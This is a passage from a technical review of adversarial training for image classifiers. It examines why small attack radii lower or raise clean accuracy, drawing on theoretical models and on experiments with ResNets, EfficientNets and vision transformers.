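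Class separation does not determine the loss of clean accuracy. If it did, accuracy on CIFAR-10 would stay flat up to about 27 grey levels, but Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 lost 2.0 points at a radius of one grey level. In Yang and colleagues' own networks, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 10.3 points on CIFAR-10 at 8 grey levels and by 3.1 points on Restricted ImageNet at 1.3 grey levels, an eighteenth of the radius at which the classes could first overlap.

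The theorem proves that a good classifier exists, but doesn't show how to find it from a limited number of examples. The classifier in the proof depends on an image's distance to every possible cat image, not just those in the training set. With only the training set, the closest equivalent is to give each image the label of the training image with the most similar pixels, which works badly for photographs.

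Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to poor generalisation. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of the clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of the clean test images, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 points for standard training. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the adversarially trained network's clean test accuracy to 85.20%. This recovers only a small part of the loss, but it supports their view that the labels themselves don't make the loss unavoidable. Their explanation doesn't account for the radius at which the loss should begin.

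Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that the balls do overlap on CIFAR-10 at 8 grey levels. In their example, a perturbation within this radius makes a training image of a bird look like a deer. This is consistent with the separation Yang and colleagues measured, because they could only measure distances between images in the dataset, and this deer isn't one of them. But such an overlap can't directly cause errors on the test set, since no test image is within 56 grey levels of a training image from another class. Any harm would have to be indirect. For instance, forcing the label "bird" onto everything near an ambiguous bird might distort the decision boundary elsewhere.

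Balaji and colleagues address this by giving each training image its own radius. The radius grows if the network still classifies the image correctly under a slightly stronger attack, and shrinks if the network fails at the current one. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 83.20% to 87.26%, while robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 42.4% to 41.2%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 55.11% to 63.90% and robust accuracy fell from 19.9% to 17.1%. Images that ended up with small radii often looked ambiguous to the researchers.

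The individual radii may not be the only reason for the method's clean accuracy. Whenever the network misclassifies an unaltered image, the algorithm trains on that image without perturbing it. The method is therefore partly co-training, which tends to raise clean accuracy even without individual radii.

If the tolerable radius differs from image to image, the loss of clean accuracy at radius ε depends on how many images have a tolerable radius smaller than ε. A dataset with no very ambiguous images would lose no accuracy over a range of small radii. A dataset with a few such images would lose a little accuracy even at tiny radii, and the loss would grow gradually as ε exceeded the tolerable radius of more images.

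### Weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial problem in which adversarial training must lower clean accuracy, even with unlimited data. The label y is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

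With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. Standard training therefore relies on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε can move each weak feature towards the wrong label, which changes its mean from ηy to (η − ε)y. At ε = 0.06 the mean is −0.03y, and a classifier that averages the weak features is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack barely affects the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this setting, once ε reaches 2η, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

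The effect on training is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which adds up the features with weights wᵢ. The attack lowers the score for the correct label by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If feature i has strength ηᵢ and a positive weight, its average contribution under attack is

> wᵢ(ηᵢ − ε)

The perturbation radius ε acts as a cut-off on feature strength. Features stronger than ε still help, but weaker ones do harm on average and add noise, so adversarial training sets their weights to zero. In this problem, a large enough radius removes every weak feature, and clean accuracy falls to the 95% that the strong feature provides.

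Clean accuracy falls abruptly if all the weak features have the same strength. The classifier with the highest robust accuracy weights each feature by the evidence it still provides under attack. With the numbers above, the sign of the strong feature gets a weight of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and each weak feature gets a weight of 2(η − ε). The middle column of the table below gives this classifier's clean accuracy.

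Real features presumably differ in strength. Suppose the weak features have strengths spread evenly between zero and a maximum H, and leave out the strong feature. The best linear classifier gives each feature a weight proportional to ηᵢ − ε, or zero if that is negative. The ratio of signal to noise on clean inputs then shrinks by a factor of

> √(1 − e) × (1 + e/2), where e = ε/H

The last column gives the resulting clean accuracy for a problem where standard training reaches 95%.

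| Radius, as a share of η or H | Equal strengths, plus a strong feature | Strengths spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.95% | 95.0% |
| 0.25 | 99.94% | 94.5% |
| 0.5 | 99.89% | 92.7% |
| 0.75 | 99.25% | 87.1% |
| 0.9 | 95.1% | 77.5% |

With equal strengths, clean accuracy barely changes up to 0.5η, then drops by four points between 0.75η and 0.9η, which would look like a threshold on a measured curve. If the strengths are evenly spread instead, there is no radius at which the loss in accuracy begins. For small ε, the loss grows with the square of the radius, because the weights start at the values that are best for clean accuracy and small changes from there reduce accuracy only slightly.

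Clean accuracy can also fall more steeply from the start, roughly in proportion to the radius, if the number of features with strength near t grows like 1/t² as t shrinks. The feature model can therefore produce almost any curve, depending on the mix of feature strengths, and nobody seems to have measured that mix in a deep network.

Tsipras and colleagues checked the cut-off in a simple case by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, with each pixel as a feature. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that hardly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation.

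They also report clean accuracy for deep networks trained only on adversarial images. On MNIST, training at an L-infinity radius of 25 grey levels did not reduce accuracy (99.36%, against 99.31% with standard training), but accuracy fell by 0.3 points at 51 grey levels and by 1.9 points at 76. This is the clearest example in any published sweep of a range of radii with no loss of accuracy. It fits the feature model, since handwritten digits are nearly black and white and most informative pixels differ by far more than 25 grey levels.

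Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 92.20% with standard training, 91.77% with adversarial training at an L2 radius of 0.08, and 88.38% at 0.31. If the drop in accuracy were proportional to the radius, the 3.8 points lost at 0.31 would imply a drop of about 1 point at 0.08, but the actual drop was 0.4 points. The difference is roughly twice the typical difference between two runs, so it is only a hint that accuracy falls slowly at first, as it would with an even spread of strengths. The ImageNet measurements suggest the opposite, since ResNet-18 lost accuracy fastest at radii near zero.

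Yang and colleagues object that the artificial problem, unlike real images, has classes that aren't separated, since the strong feature is sometimes wrong and a normal distribution has unlimited tails. They are right that the theorem doesn't apply to separated data. But Tsipras and colleagues had already made a weaker claim that this objection doesn't refute: even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, the best trained networks may still depend on weak features, and will lose accuracy when adversarial training removes those features.

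*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) supports part of this claim. Li and Li analysed a small convolutional network on artificial images made of patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the image's class, and many more contain a weak one, about as large as the background noise. The perturbation radius is far smaller than the distance between classes. They proved that standard training learns mainly the weak features, because these are so numerous, and that adversarial training shifts the network towards the strong ones.

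In this setting the strong features are enough to classify clean images, so ignoring the weak ones does not reduce clean accuracy. Real images can behave as in Tsipras and colleagues' model only if some of them are recognisable by their weak features alone.

### An exact threshold in linear regression

There is one setting in which the solution provably stays the same up to a critical radius. Linear regression predicts a number y as a weighted sum xᵀβ of the inputs x, where β lists the weights. An attacker who adds Δ to the input changes the prediction by Δᵀβ. The dual norm ‖β‖* is defined as the largest value of Δᵀβ over all changes of size 1, so an attacker with radius δ can move the prediction by up to δ‖β‖* in either direction. (The L2 norm is its own dual. The dual of the L-infinity norm is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights.) The attacker moves the prediction further from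 y, so the worst squared error is

> (|y − xᵀβ| + δ‖β‖*)²

Adversarial training minimises the average of this expression over the training data. In this expression, a penalty on large weights replaces the attack.

Take a single training point with x = (1, 1) and y = 1, under an L2 attack. For any given prediction, equal weights have the smallest L2 norm, so β = (t, t) for some t, with norm √2·t. For t between 0 and 0.5, the expression inside the brackets is

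> 1 − 2t + √2·δt = 1 − (2 − √2·δ)t

If δ is below √2, this expression falls as t grows, so training raises t to 0.5, where the prediction is exactly right. A larger t would only add error. If δ is above √2, the expression rises with t, so t = 0 is best. The trained weights are therefore (0.5, 0.5) at radii of 0.01, 1 and 1.41, and (0, 0) at 1.42. The threshold is √2 because that is the length of x, so an attacker with that radius can move the input to (0, 0), where every choice of weights predicts zero.

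By contrast, ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖β‖² to the squared error, gives t = 1/(2 + λ) on the same point, so t starts to shrink as soon as λ is above zero. The squared error is flat around a perfect fit, so even the slightest penalty moves the solution, but the absolute error |y − xᵀβ| has a sharp corner there, and a weak penalty can't move the solution off it.

Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved that such a threshold exists whenever a linear model has more weights than data points and can fit all of them. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, then found its exact value. Many choices of weights fit the training data perfectly in such a model, and the minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the smallest dual norm. According to their theorem,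 it minimises the adversarial loss for every radius up to

> δ̄ = 1 / (n · max |αᵢ|)

and for no larger radius. Here n is the number of training points, and α is the list of n numbers that maximises αᵀy while keeping ‖Xᵀα‖ at 1 or less, where X is the table of training inputs. For the single point above, α = 1/√2, which gives δ̄ = √2 again.

The threshold shrinks as the number of training inputs grows. If n inputs all have length ℓ and lie at right angles to one another, and their targets are equal in magnitude, the formula gives a threshold of δ̄ = ℓ/√n. For 100 such inputs, the threshold is a tenth of the length of an input.

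Under L2 attacks, the theorem implies that clean accuracy stays constant at every radius up to δ̄. Standard training by gradient descent from zero weights also ends at the interpolator with the smallest L2 norm, so it produces the same model as adversarial training. Under L-infinity attacks, the two methods produce different models. With x = (2, 1) and y = 1, for example, standard training gives weights of (0.4, 0.2), but adversarial training gives (0.5, 0), the interpolator with the smallest L1 norm, at every radius above zero and below 2. This difference in weights could raise or lower clean accuracy, depending on whether the true relationship involves few inputs or many.

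### Linear classifiers below the data margin

A similar result holds for classification. In *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) studied linear classifiers for two classes that a flat boundary can separate. The margin is the greatest distance such a boundary can have from its nearest training point. If the L2 radius is smaller than the margin, adversarial training converges to the same boundary as standard training. Standard training already converges to the boundary furthest from the data, which is also the most robust to L2 attacks. If the radius exceeds the margin, adversarial training behaves like standard training with an explicit penalty on large weights.

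The L-infinity case is smooth even below the margin. A single training point at (2, 1) with label +1 shows why. Under an L-infinity attack of radius ε, the best unit-length weights maximise

> (2 − ε)w₁ + (1 − ε)w₂

so they point in the direction (2 − ε, 1 − ε). This direction turns steadily as ε grows, and at ε = 1 it ignores the weaker input altogether. An L2 attack subtracts the same amount from the score whatever the direction, so the best direction stays at (2, 1). A threshold in linear models therefore depends on the norm of the attack matching the norm that standard training favours implicitly. The contrast between the L2 and L-infinity runs on ImageNet seems to fit, but the difference in scale between the norms already accounts for it.

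These results also describe where training ends up if it runs forever. Li and colleagues showed that the error in the boundary's direction shrinks only like 1/log T after T steps of standard training, but roughly like 1/√T with a suitable L2 attack. Similarly, *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) found that standard training may need exponentially many steps to reach a large margin, while adversarial training needs only polynomially many. A network with standard training and one with adversarial training can therefore differ when training stops, even if the radius is below the threshold and both are heading for the same boundary.

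Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, give an upper bound on the clean error of linear classifiers trained at perturbation radii below the margin. For L2 attacks, the classifier converges to the same boundary at every such radius, so its clean error in the limit doesn't depend on ε. In this case, the bound's smooth rise with ε reflects a looser bound, not a gradual loss of clean accuracy.

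It is unclear how much of this applies to deep networks. The regression theorem assumes a linear model that fits every training point and exactly minimizes the loss. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks fit nearly all the clean training images with or without adversarial training, but adversarial training at 8/255 still lowered test accuracy by 10 points. That radius may be above the threshold, but nobody has a formula for a deep network's threshold.

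### A cost that sampling error hides

A cost can also be present at every radius but make no practical difference, because the error from having limited data is larger. Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, showed this for linear regression with d inputs and n training points. Even without an attack, random noise in the data shifts the estimated weights by order √(d/n). Training against an L2 attack of radius ε shifts them by order ε. The weights from standard and adversarial training are therefore indistinguishable when ε is much smaller than √(d/n), and clearly different when ε is much larger.

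The "phase transition" in the title refers to this change of regime. The researchers stress that they don't mean a sudden change at one exact radius, like ice melting at a fixed temperature.

For deep networks, one proposed stand-in for the critical radius is the radius at which the adversarial training loss equals the test loss of a standard-trained network. A ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 had a test loss of 0.184 with standard training and an adversarial training loss of 0.180 at an L-infinity radius of 0.5/255. This puts the critical radius at about 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the conventional 8/255. Because the definition compares losses, it can't show that smaller radii leave clean accuracy unchanged. It does suggest that most published CIFAR-10 sweeps, which start at 1/255 or 2/255, begin above the range where any flat stretch in clean accuracy would be.

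*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to classifiers with decision boundaries of any shape. Inputs have d dimensions, each running from 0 to 1, and the attacker can move an input by a distance r in the L2 norm. Label 1 has probability q(x) at each input x, and the best ordinary classifier picks it wherever q(x) is at least one half. The paper examines how close any method can get to that classifier's error rate when the attacker is active and the method has only n examples to learn from.

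The argument considers islands, small regions where the more likely label differs from the one around them. A classifier can follow an island's outline, but then an attacker can push nearby inputs across the border, which adds error proportional to r. It can also ignore the island and misclassify the inputs inside, which adds less error if the island is narrow. When q changes at most in proportion to distance (a smoothness of 1), the two errors are equal at a width of about √r, so the best robust classifier ignores islands narrower than that.

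Limited data have a similar effect. With a smoothness of 1, the best classifier trained on n examples smooths over a width of about n^(−1/(2+d)). For a million examples in four dimensions, this width is 0.1. The classifier already can't detect islands narrower than that, so ignoring those narrower than √r doesn't reduce accuracy until √r exceeds 0.1, or r exceeds 0.01.

The full result also depends on how many inputs are ambiguous. The margin exponent α describes this: the share of inputs with q(x) within t of one half is at most a constant times t^α. When the smoothness β is the same in every direction and αβ is below 1, the smallest achievable excess error is, up to constants,

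> n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1))

The n term is the estimation error and the r term is the error the attack adds. This is a minimax rate, the best any method can guarantee for the hardest problem with the given smoothness and ambiguity. With β = 1, α = 1/2, d = 4 and a million examples, the estimation term is n^(−1/4), or 0.032, and the attack term is r^(3/4).

| Radius r | Estimation term | Attack term |
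|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.178 |

The terms balance at r = 0.01, the same radius as the transition in the argument about islands. The attack term has no threshold. Its exponent is below 1, so it rises most steeply at zero, and at a small radius it is small only relative to the estimation error.

The excess error in this formula is the error under attack, which isn't the same as the loss of clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues deal with clean accuracy separately, by capping the ordinary excess error at some budget b and asking how robust a classifier can be within it. They did this for β of at most 1 and αβ below 1, and found three regimes. With β = 1 and α = 1/2 they are:

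| Budget b for ordinary excess error | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|
| Below r^(3/2) | r^(1/2) |
| Between r^(3/2) and r^(3/4) | r·b^(−1/3) |
| Above r^(3/4) | r^(3/4) |

In the middle regime, every reduction in clean error makes the classifier less robust. With a budget above r^(3/4), giving up clean accuracy brings no further gain in robustness.

With a million examples in four dimensions, the best achievable clean excess error is of order 0.032. At radii r below about 0.01, the attack term r^(3/4) is smaller than this, so a single classifier can achieve the best rate for both clean and robust error. At r = 0.1, no single classifier can do both, because keeping the clean excess error near 0.032 raises the error added by the attack from about 0.18 to 0.32, and bringing that back down to 0.18 raises the clean excess error to about 0.18. The two goals begin to conflict at the radius where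 the estimation and attack terms are about equal, which is about 0.01 here.

In theory, clean accuracy stays flat below that radius, but only up to constant factors. Clean error could therefore double without contradicting the theory, while the measured effects in dispute are a few tenths of a point. In a simulation with 400 examples, Zhang and colleagues chose the amount of smoothing to suit the attack, and excess error on clean data rose modestly at the larger radii.

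The theory bounds the best achievable risk and does not describe trained networks. A network trained with PGD may do worse than the bound at every radius, or better on an easy problem. The formula is also uninformative at the dimension of real images. For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, the estimation term and the balancing radius are both close to 1 with a million examples. The formula becomes informative only if photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels.

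### Sharp thresholds and smooth costs

The explanations imply different curves for clean accuracy, and they also disagree about what would move the radius where the fall becomes visible.

| Explanation | Shape of the curve | What sets the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Separated classes | Flat, then falling | Distance between the closest images of different classes |
| Tolerable radii that differ by image | Gradual | How many images are ambiguous |
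| Weak features of equal strength | Nearly flat, then a steep drop | Strength of the features |
| Weak features of many strengths | Gradual | Mix of strengths |
| Linear regression, L2 attack | Exactly flat, then a sudden change | Layout and number of training points |
| Sampling error | Smooth, but hidden at first | Size of the training set |

Only class separation and exact fitting produce a sharp threshold. Class separation would put the threshold at radii tens of times too large, and exact fitting has been proved to produce one only in linear models. The ImageNet curves don't support a sharp threshold either, because accuracy tended to fall fastest near zero radius. A mix of feature strengths, with many very weak features, fits that shape best, but the model is so flexible that a good fit is weak evidence for it.

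Changing the training set size would distinguish between some of these explanations. If sampling error hides the cost, it should appear at smaller radii with more data. In the four-dimensional example, the balancing radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so eight times as much data would halve it. If feature strength determines the cut-off, the radius should hardly change, because extra examples don't make a feature stronger. Training the same network at several small radii, on both an eighth of ImageNet and the full dataset, would test this with enough random seeds.

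## When do weak adversarial examples raise clean accuracy?

Nearly all the reported gains in clean accuracy come from training on both clean and adversarial images, often with a few parameters reserved for each kind, while the losses measured so far come from networks trained on adversarial images alone. The reports of gains go back to 2014, and some involve radii that aren't small.

### Early gains on MNIST

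Goodfellow and colleagues reported that MNIST error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten of the 10,000 test images. In a better test, they enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and trained it on the half-and-half mixture of clean and adversarial images with five different seeds. Four runs had an error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%. The same network had an error of 1.14% with standard training, so the average run made 36 fewer mistakes, far more than the spread between seeds. Part of the improvement may come from a new stopping rule, since they chose the length of training by the error on adversarial validation images instead of clean ones.

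Their radius, a quarter of the pixel range, is weak only in the sense that the digits stay readable.

*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) tested a penalty on the size of the loss's gradient, which has nearly the same effect as training on adversarial examples when perturbations are small. An L2 penalty reduced the error of the original small network from 0.94% to 0.78% and that of a convolutional network from 0.45% to 0.39%, a difference of six images.

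MNIST leaves little room for gains like these today. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) trained a plain four-layer convolutional network as a baseline for a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training. The baseline reached 99.48% accuracy after 20 epochs of standard training, making 52 mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues' best network averaged 78 mistakes, but it could not use the pixels' spatial arrangement.

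### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, developed a version that doesn't need labels. Their attack looks for the perturbation r that changes the network's own prediction the most:

> maximise over ‖r‖ ≤ ε: D(r) = KL[ p(y | x), p(y | x + r) ]

Here the norm is L2, p(y | x) is the network's class probabilities for image x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Training minimises the usual loss on the clean image plus D at the worst r. D doesn't involve the true label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

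D is zero at r = 0 and positive elsewhere, so its gradient at the image itself is zero and can't be used to find the worst r. To estimate it, the method takes a tiny step in a random direction, computes the gradient of D there, and rescales that gradient to length ε. Repeating this would bring r closer to the most sensitive direction, but Miyato and colleagues found that one round was enough. The procedure takes at most three forward and backward passes through the network.

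Close to the image, D is approximately ½ε² times a constant that measures how sensitive the prediction is in the worst direction, so halving the radius cuts the penalty to a quarter. Miyato and colleagues gave the penalty a fixed weight of 1, which makes the method almost identical to standard training at very small radii. For linear regression, the penalty is proportional to ε² times the squared length of the weights, which is the ridge penalty discussed earlier.

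Their cleanest comparison used two artificial problems with only 16 training points each, repeated 50 times with new data. With each method at its best settings, adversarial and virtual adversarial training both gave much lower test error than dropout, a penalty on large weights, or random perturbations of a fixed length. On MNIST, virtual adversarial training beat all the methods they compared it with except one, which used a more elaborate generative model. A network can easily overfit on all of these problems.

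### The first attempts on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained networks on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, but gave each adversarial image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one. They drew a new radius for each image, between 0 and 16 grey levels and about 6 on average. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6% for Inception v3, a convolutional network, and from 78.7% to 78.1% for a deeper version. They suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which helps a network that overfits a small dataset but hurts one that already underfits a large dataset.

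They also compared several one-step attacks at an earlier point in training. One of these used a very small L2 radius, moving each image along its gradient by an L2 length of ε. If they drew ε as in their main experiment, it never exceeded 16 on the 0–255 scale, or 0.063 on the 0–1 scale. Co-training with this attack gave a clean accuracy of 76.8%, the same as standard training, in one run of each.

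The same comparison included random noise that moved each pixel value up or down by ε. Clean accuracy was 76.5% with this noise and 76.3% with the attack from the main experiment. Much of the half-point loss may therefore have come from distorting the images at all, though variation between random seeds makes differences this small uncertain.

### AdvProp: separate normalisation for adversarial images

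Xie and colleagues thought that co-training failed on ImageNet because of batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer subtracts each feature's mean over the batch and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. It also keeps running averages of these means and standard deviations to use at test time. If clean and adversarial images produce features with different means, one set of averages fits neither kind well.

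Their method, AdvProp, gives the network a second, auxiliary set of normalisation layers and shares all other weights. Each training step has three parts:

1. PGD attacks a clean batch, with the auxiliary layers switched on, to produce an adversarial copy.
2. The clean batch passes through the main layers and the adversarial copy through the auxiliary ones.
3. The two losses are added, and one update adjusts all the weights.

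After training, the auxiliary layers go, so the final network is no larger than a standard one.

EfficientNet-B3 lost 3.5 points of clean accuracy when it trained only on adversarial images at a radius of 4/255. With AdvProp at the same radius, it reached 81.8%, just above the 81.7% from standard training. Across EfficientNet sizes B0 to B7, with the best radius for each, AdvProp added at most 0.4 points to networks smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 to networks larger than B4.

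Xie and colleagues tried radii of 1 to 4 grey levels at every size. The accuracy gains below are in percentage points, relative to standard training with the same augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and colour changes).

| Network | Standard training (%) | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| B1 | 79.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
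| B2 | 80.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| B3 | 81.7 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| B4 | 83.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| B5 | 83.7 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| B6 | 84.2 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| B7 | 84.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.7 |

Small networks do best at the smallest radius and large ones at the largest. The number of PGD steps also rises with the radius, from one to five, so the table shows the combined effect of both. Larger EfficientNets also take larger images, so it is hard to tell whether capacity or resolution determines the best radius.

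Most individual entries in this table are too small to trust. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, as ResNet-50 runs do, picking the best of four radii adds about 0.1 points by chance. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, since all eight networks gained accuracy at a radius of 1/255, by 0.3 points on average. The average gain at 4/255 was almost the same.

### How much do the separate layers matter?

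Xie and colleagues also ran co-training with a single set of normalisation layers at 4/255. Accuracy was lower than with AdvProp by 0.9 points for B0, about 0.5 points for the middle sizes, and 0.1 points for B7. B7 still reached 85.1%, 0.6 points above standard training, so nearly all of its gain with AdvProp came from co-training rather than from separate normalisation layers.

On ResNets, the separate layers made the difference between a loss and a gain.

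| Network | Standard training (%) | Co-training, all shared (points) | AdvProp (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3 | −1.8 | +0.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0 | −2.0 | +0.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3 | −1.4 | +0.8 |

Xie and colleagues attribute their success with shared layers on B7 to the model's size and to their radius, which was a quarter of the maximum Kurakin and colleagues used. But even ResNet-200, the largest ResNet Xie and colleagues tried, lost accuracy at that radius when it shared all its layers, so the architecture or the training recipe must matter as well.

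A few normalisation parameters can greatly affect a network's clean accuracy. When Xie and colleagues tested an AdvProp-trained B3 on clean images, replacing the main normalisation layers with the auxiliary ones lowered its accuracy from 81.8% to 78.6%, even though all the other weights stayed the same. A B3 trained only on adversarial images had a similar accuracy of 78.2%.

Training in two stages recovers much of the lost accuracy without any separate parameters. Xie and colleagues trained networks on adversarial images for 175 epochs and then switched to clean ones. B3's final accuracy was 0.2 points below standard training, and B7's was 0.3 points above it.

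### One extra token is enough

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, showed that mismatched averages can't be the main problem. They trained a ResNet-50 whose normalisation layers used the same means and standard deviations for clean and adversarial images but had separate learned scales and offsets for each, and it did as well as AdvProp. They also tried two kinds of normalisation that work on one image at a time and so don't use batch averages. These networks still failed to keep their robust accuracy when clean and adversarial images shared everything, and separate scales and offsets fixed this too.

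Rebuffi and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of separate parameters that would work in a vision transformer. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It also adds a classification token, whose starting values are learned in training. The tokens exchange information through many layers. The researchers gave the network two classification tokens, one for clean images and one for adversarial ones. This adds 768 parameters to the 86 million in ViT-B16, a standard mid-sized vision transformer. At test time, the choice of token puts the network in clean or robust mode.

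They trained on ImageNet at 4/255 with two PGD steps.

| Training of ViT-B16 | Separate parameters | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 82.64 |
| Adversarial images only | – | 76.88 |
| Co-training | none | 82.37 |
| Co-training | classification token | 83.56 |
| Co-training | normalisation scales and offsets | 83.63 |
| Co-training | position information | 83.65 |
| Co-training | layer that turns patches into tokens | 83.51 |

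The four versions with separate parameters gained between 0.87 and 1.01 points. They are almost four repeats of one experiment, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain the gains, although all four were measured against a single baseline run.

These results come from weighting the clean and adversarial losses equally. When Rebuffi and colleagues varied the weights in steps of 0.1, they got the best clean accuracy, 83.76%, with 0.4 on the clean loss and 0.6 on the adversarial loss. They chose these weights by accuracy on the ImageNet validation images, so the extra 0.2 points may be partly luck.

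It is still unclear why separate parameters help so much, but the second token may raise clean accuracy mainly by preventing catastrophic overfitting. In this failure, the network learns to resist the particular weak attack used in training but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. The training attack then no longer produces difficult images, so the network has little left to learn from them. Rebuffi and colleagues describe this failure in the fully shared network, which had a robust accuracy of 0% although adversarial images made up half of its training.

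### Why one-step attacks fail

Results with attacks that use even less compute fit that explanation. With two classification tokens and one attack step, clean accuracy was 81.31% with one method and 81.00% with another, both more than a point below standard training. Robust accuracy was zero with both methods. Two PGD steps gave 83.56% and five gave 83.60%, so nearly all of the gain comes from the second step.

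Kurakin and colleagues had encountered a related problem. An attack that takes a single step away from the true label changes the image in a predictable way, so a network can learn to identify the label from the change. Their network trained on this attack classified 85.3% of adversarial images correctly at a radius of 8/255 but only 74.9% of clean ones. An attack that steps towards an unlikely class doesn't use the true label, and training on it gave 76.3% accuracy on clean images.

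One-step attacks can raise clean accuracy, as they did for all eight EfficientNets trained with AdvProp using a single step at 1/255. One step is probably enough at so small a radius, where the loss is nearly linear. This may be an advantage of small radii, because the attack then needs only one extra pass. But the one-step failures were at 4/255 on a different architecture, so confirming that the radius explains the difference would require training one network at both radii.

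### Seven more datasets

Rebuffi and colleagues also trained ViT-S, a smaller vision transformer, with two classification tokens from scratch on seven other datasets, using four radii. SUN-397 contains photographs of scenes, RESISC-45 contains aerial images, and DMLab contains views from a simulated 3D environment. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Standard training | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
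|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.48 | 99.56 | 99.67 | 99.68 | 99.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.63 | 96.68 | 97.07 | 97.00 | 96.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.21 | 80.88 | 81.02 | 80.97 | 81.27 |
| SVHN | 97.88 | 98.38 | 98.14 | 97.83 | 96.18 |
| SUN-397 | 65.24 | 67.08 | 67.27 | 67.32 | 65.97 |
| RESISC-45 | 94.03 | 95.09 | 95.20 | 94.86 | 94.12 |
| DMLab | 55.66 | 58.94 | 57.99 | 57.81 | 53.64 |

At 1/255 and 2/255, clean accuracy rose on all seven datasets. Accuracy on SVHN and DMLab was highest at the smallest radius. The gain on SVHN was gone at 4/255, and at 8/255 accuracy was 1.7 points below standard training on SVHN and 2.0 points below on DMLab. Almost all of the gain on RESISC-45 was also gone at 8/255. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 and MNIST was highest at 8/255, though the MNIST results from 1/255 to 8/255 differed by at most 15 test images.

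The average gain over the seven datasets was 1.5 points at 1/255, 1.5 at 2/255, 1.3 at 4/255 and 0.2 at 8/255. A smaller radius preserves the gain on datasets where larger perturbations would remove it, but reducing the radius below 4/255 makes little difference to the average. The sweep didn't include radii below 1/255 (one grey level), so it doesn't show how small the radius can get before the gain disappears.

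At a radius of 1/255, co-training on clean and adversarial images raised ViT-S's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.0 points, whereas Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 lost 2.0 points when it trained on adversarial images alone. Part of this difference may come from the networks' different architectures.

Vision transformers trained from scratch on small datasets tend to do worse than convolutional networks, so these baselines had a lot of room to improve. With standard training on CIFAR-10, ViT-S scored 94.63%, while Hou and Liu's ResNet-18, a much older design, scored 95.09%. The gains of one to three points are too large to be random variation between seeds, but a convolutional network with a good training recipe might gain much less.

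### Pyramid Adversarial Training

Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, got a larger gain with large perturbations. Their attack adds three layers of change to an image. The finest layer can shift each pixel value by up to 6 grey levels. The next can shift blocks of 16×16 pixels together by up to 60, and the coarsest can shift blocks of 32×32 by up to 120. Changes to large blocks mostly look like changes in brightness or colour, so the object stays recognisable. The network trains on clean and adversarial images, using the same parameters for both.

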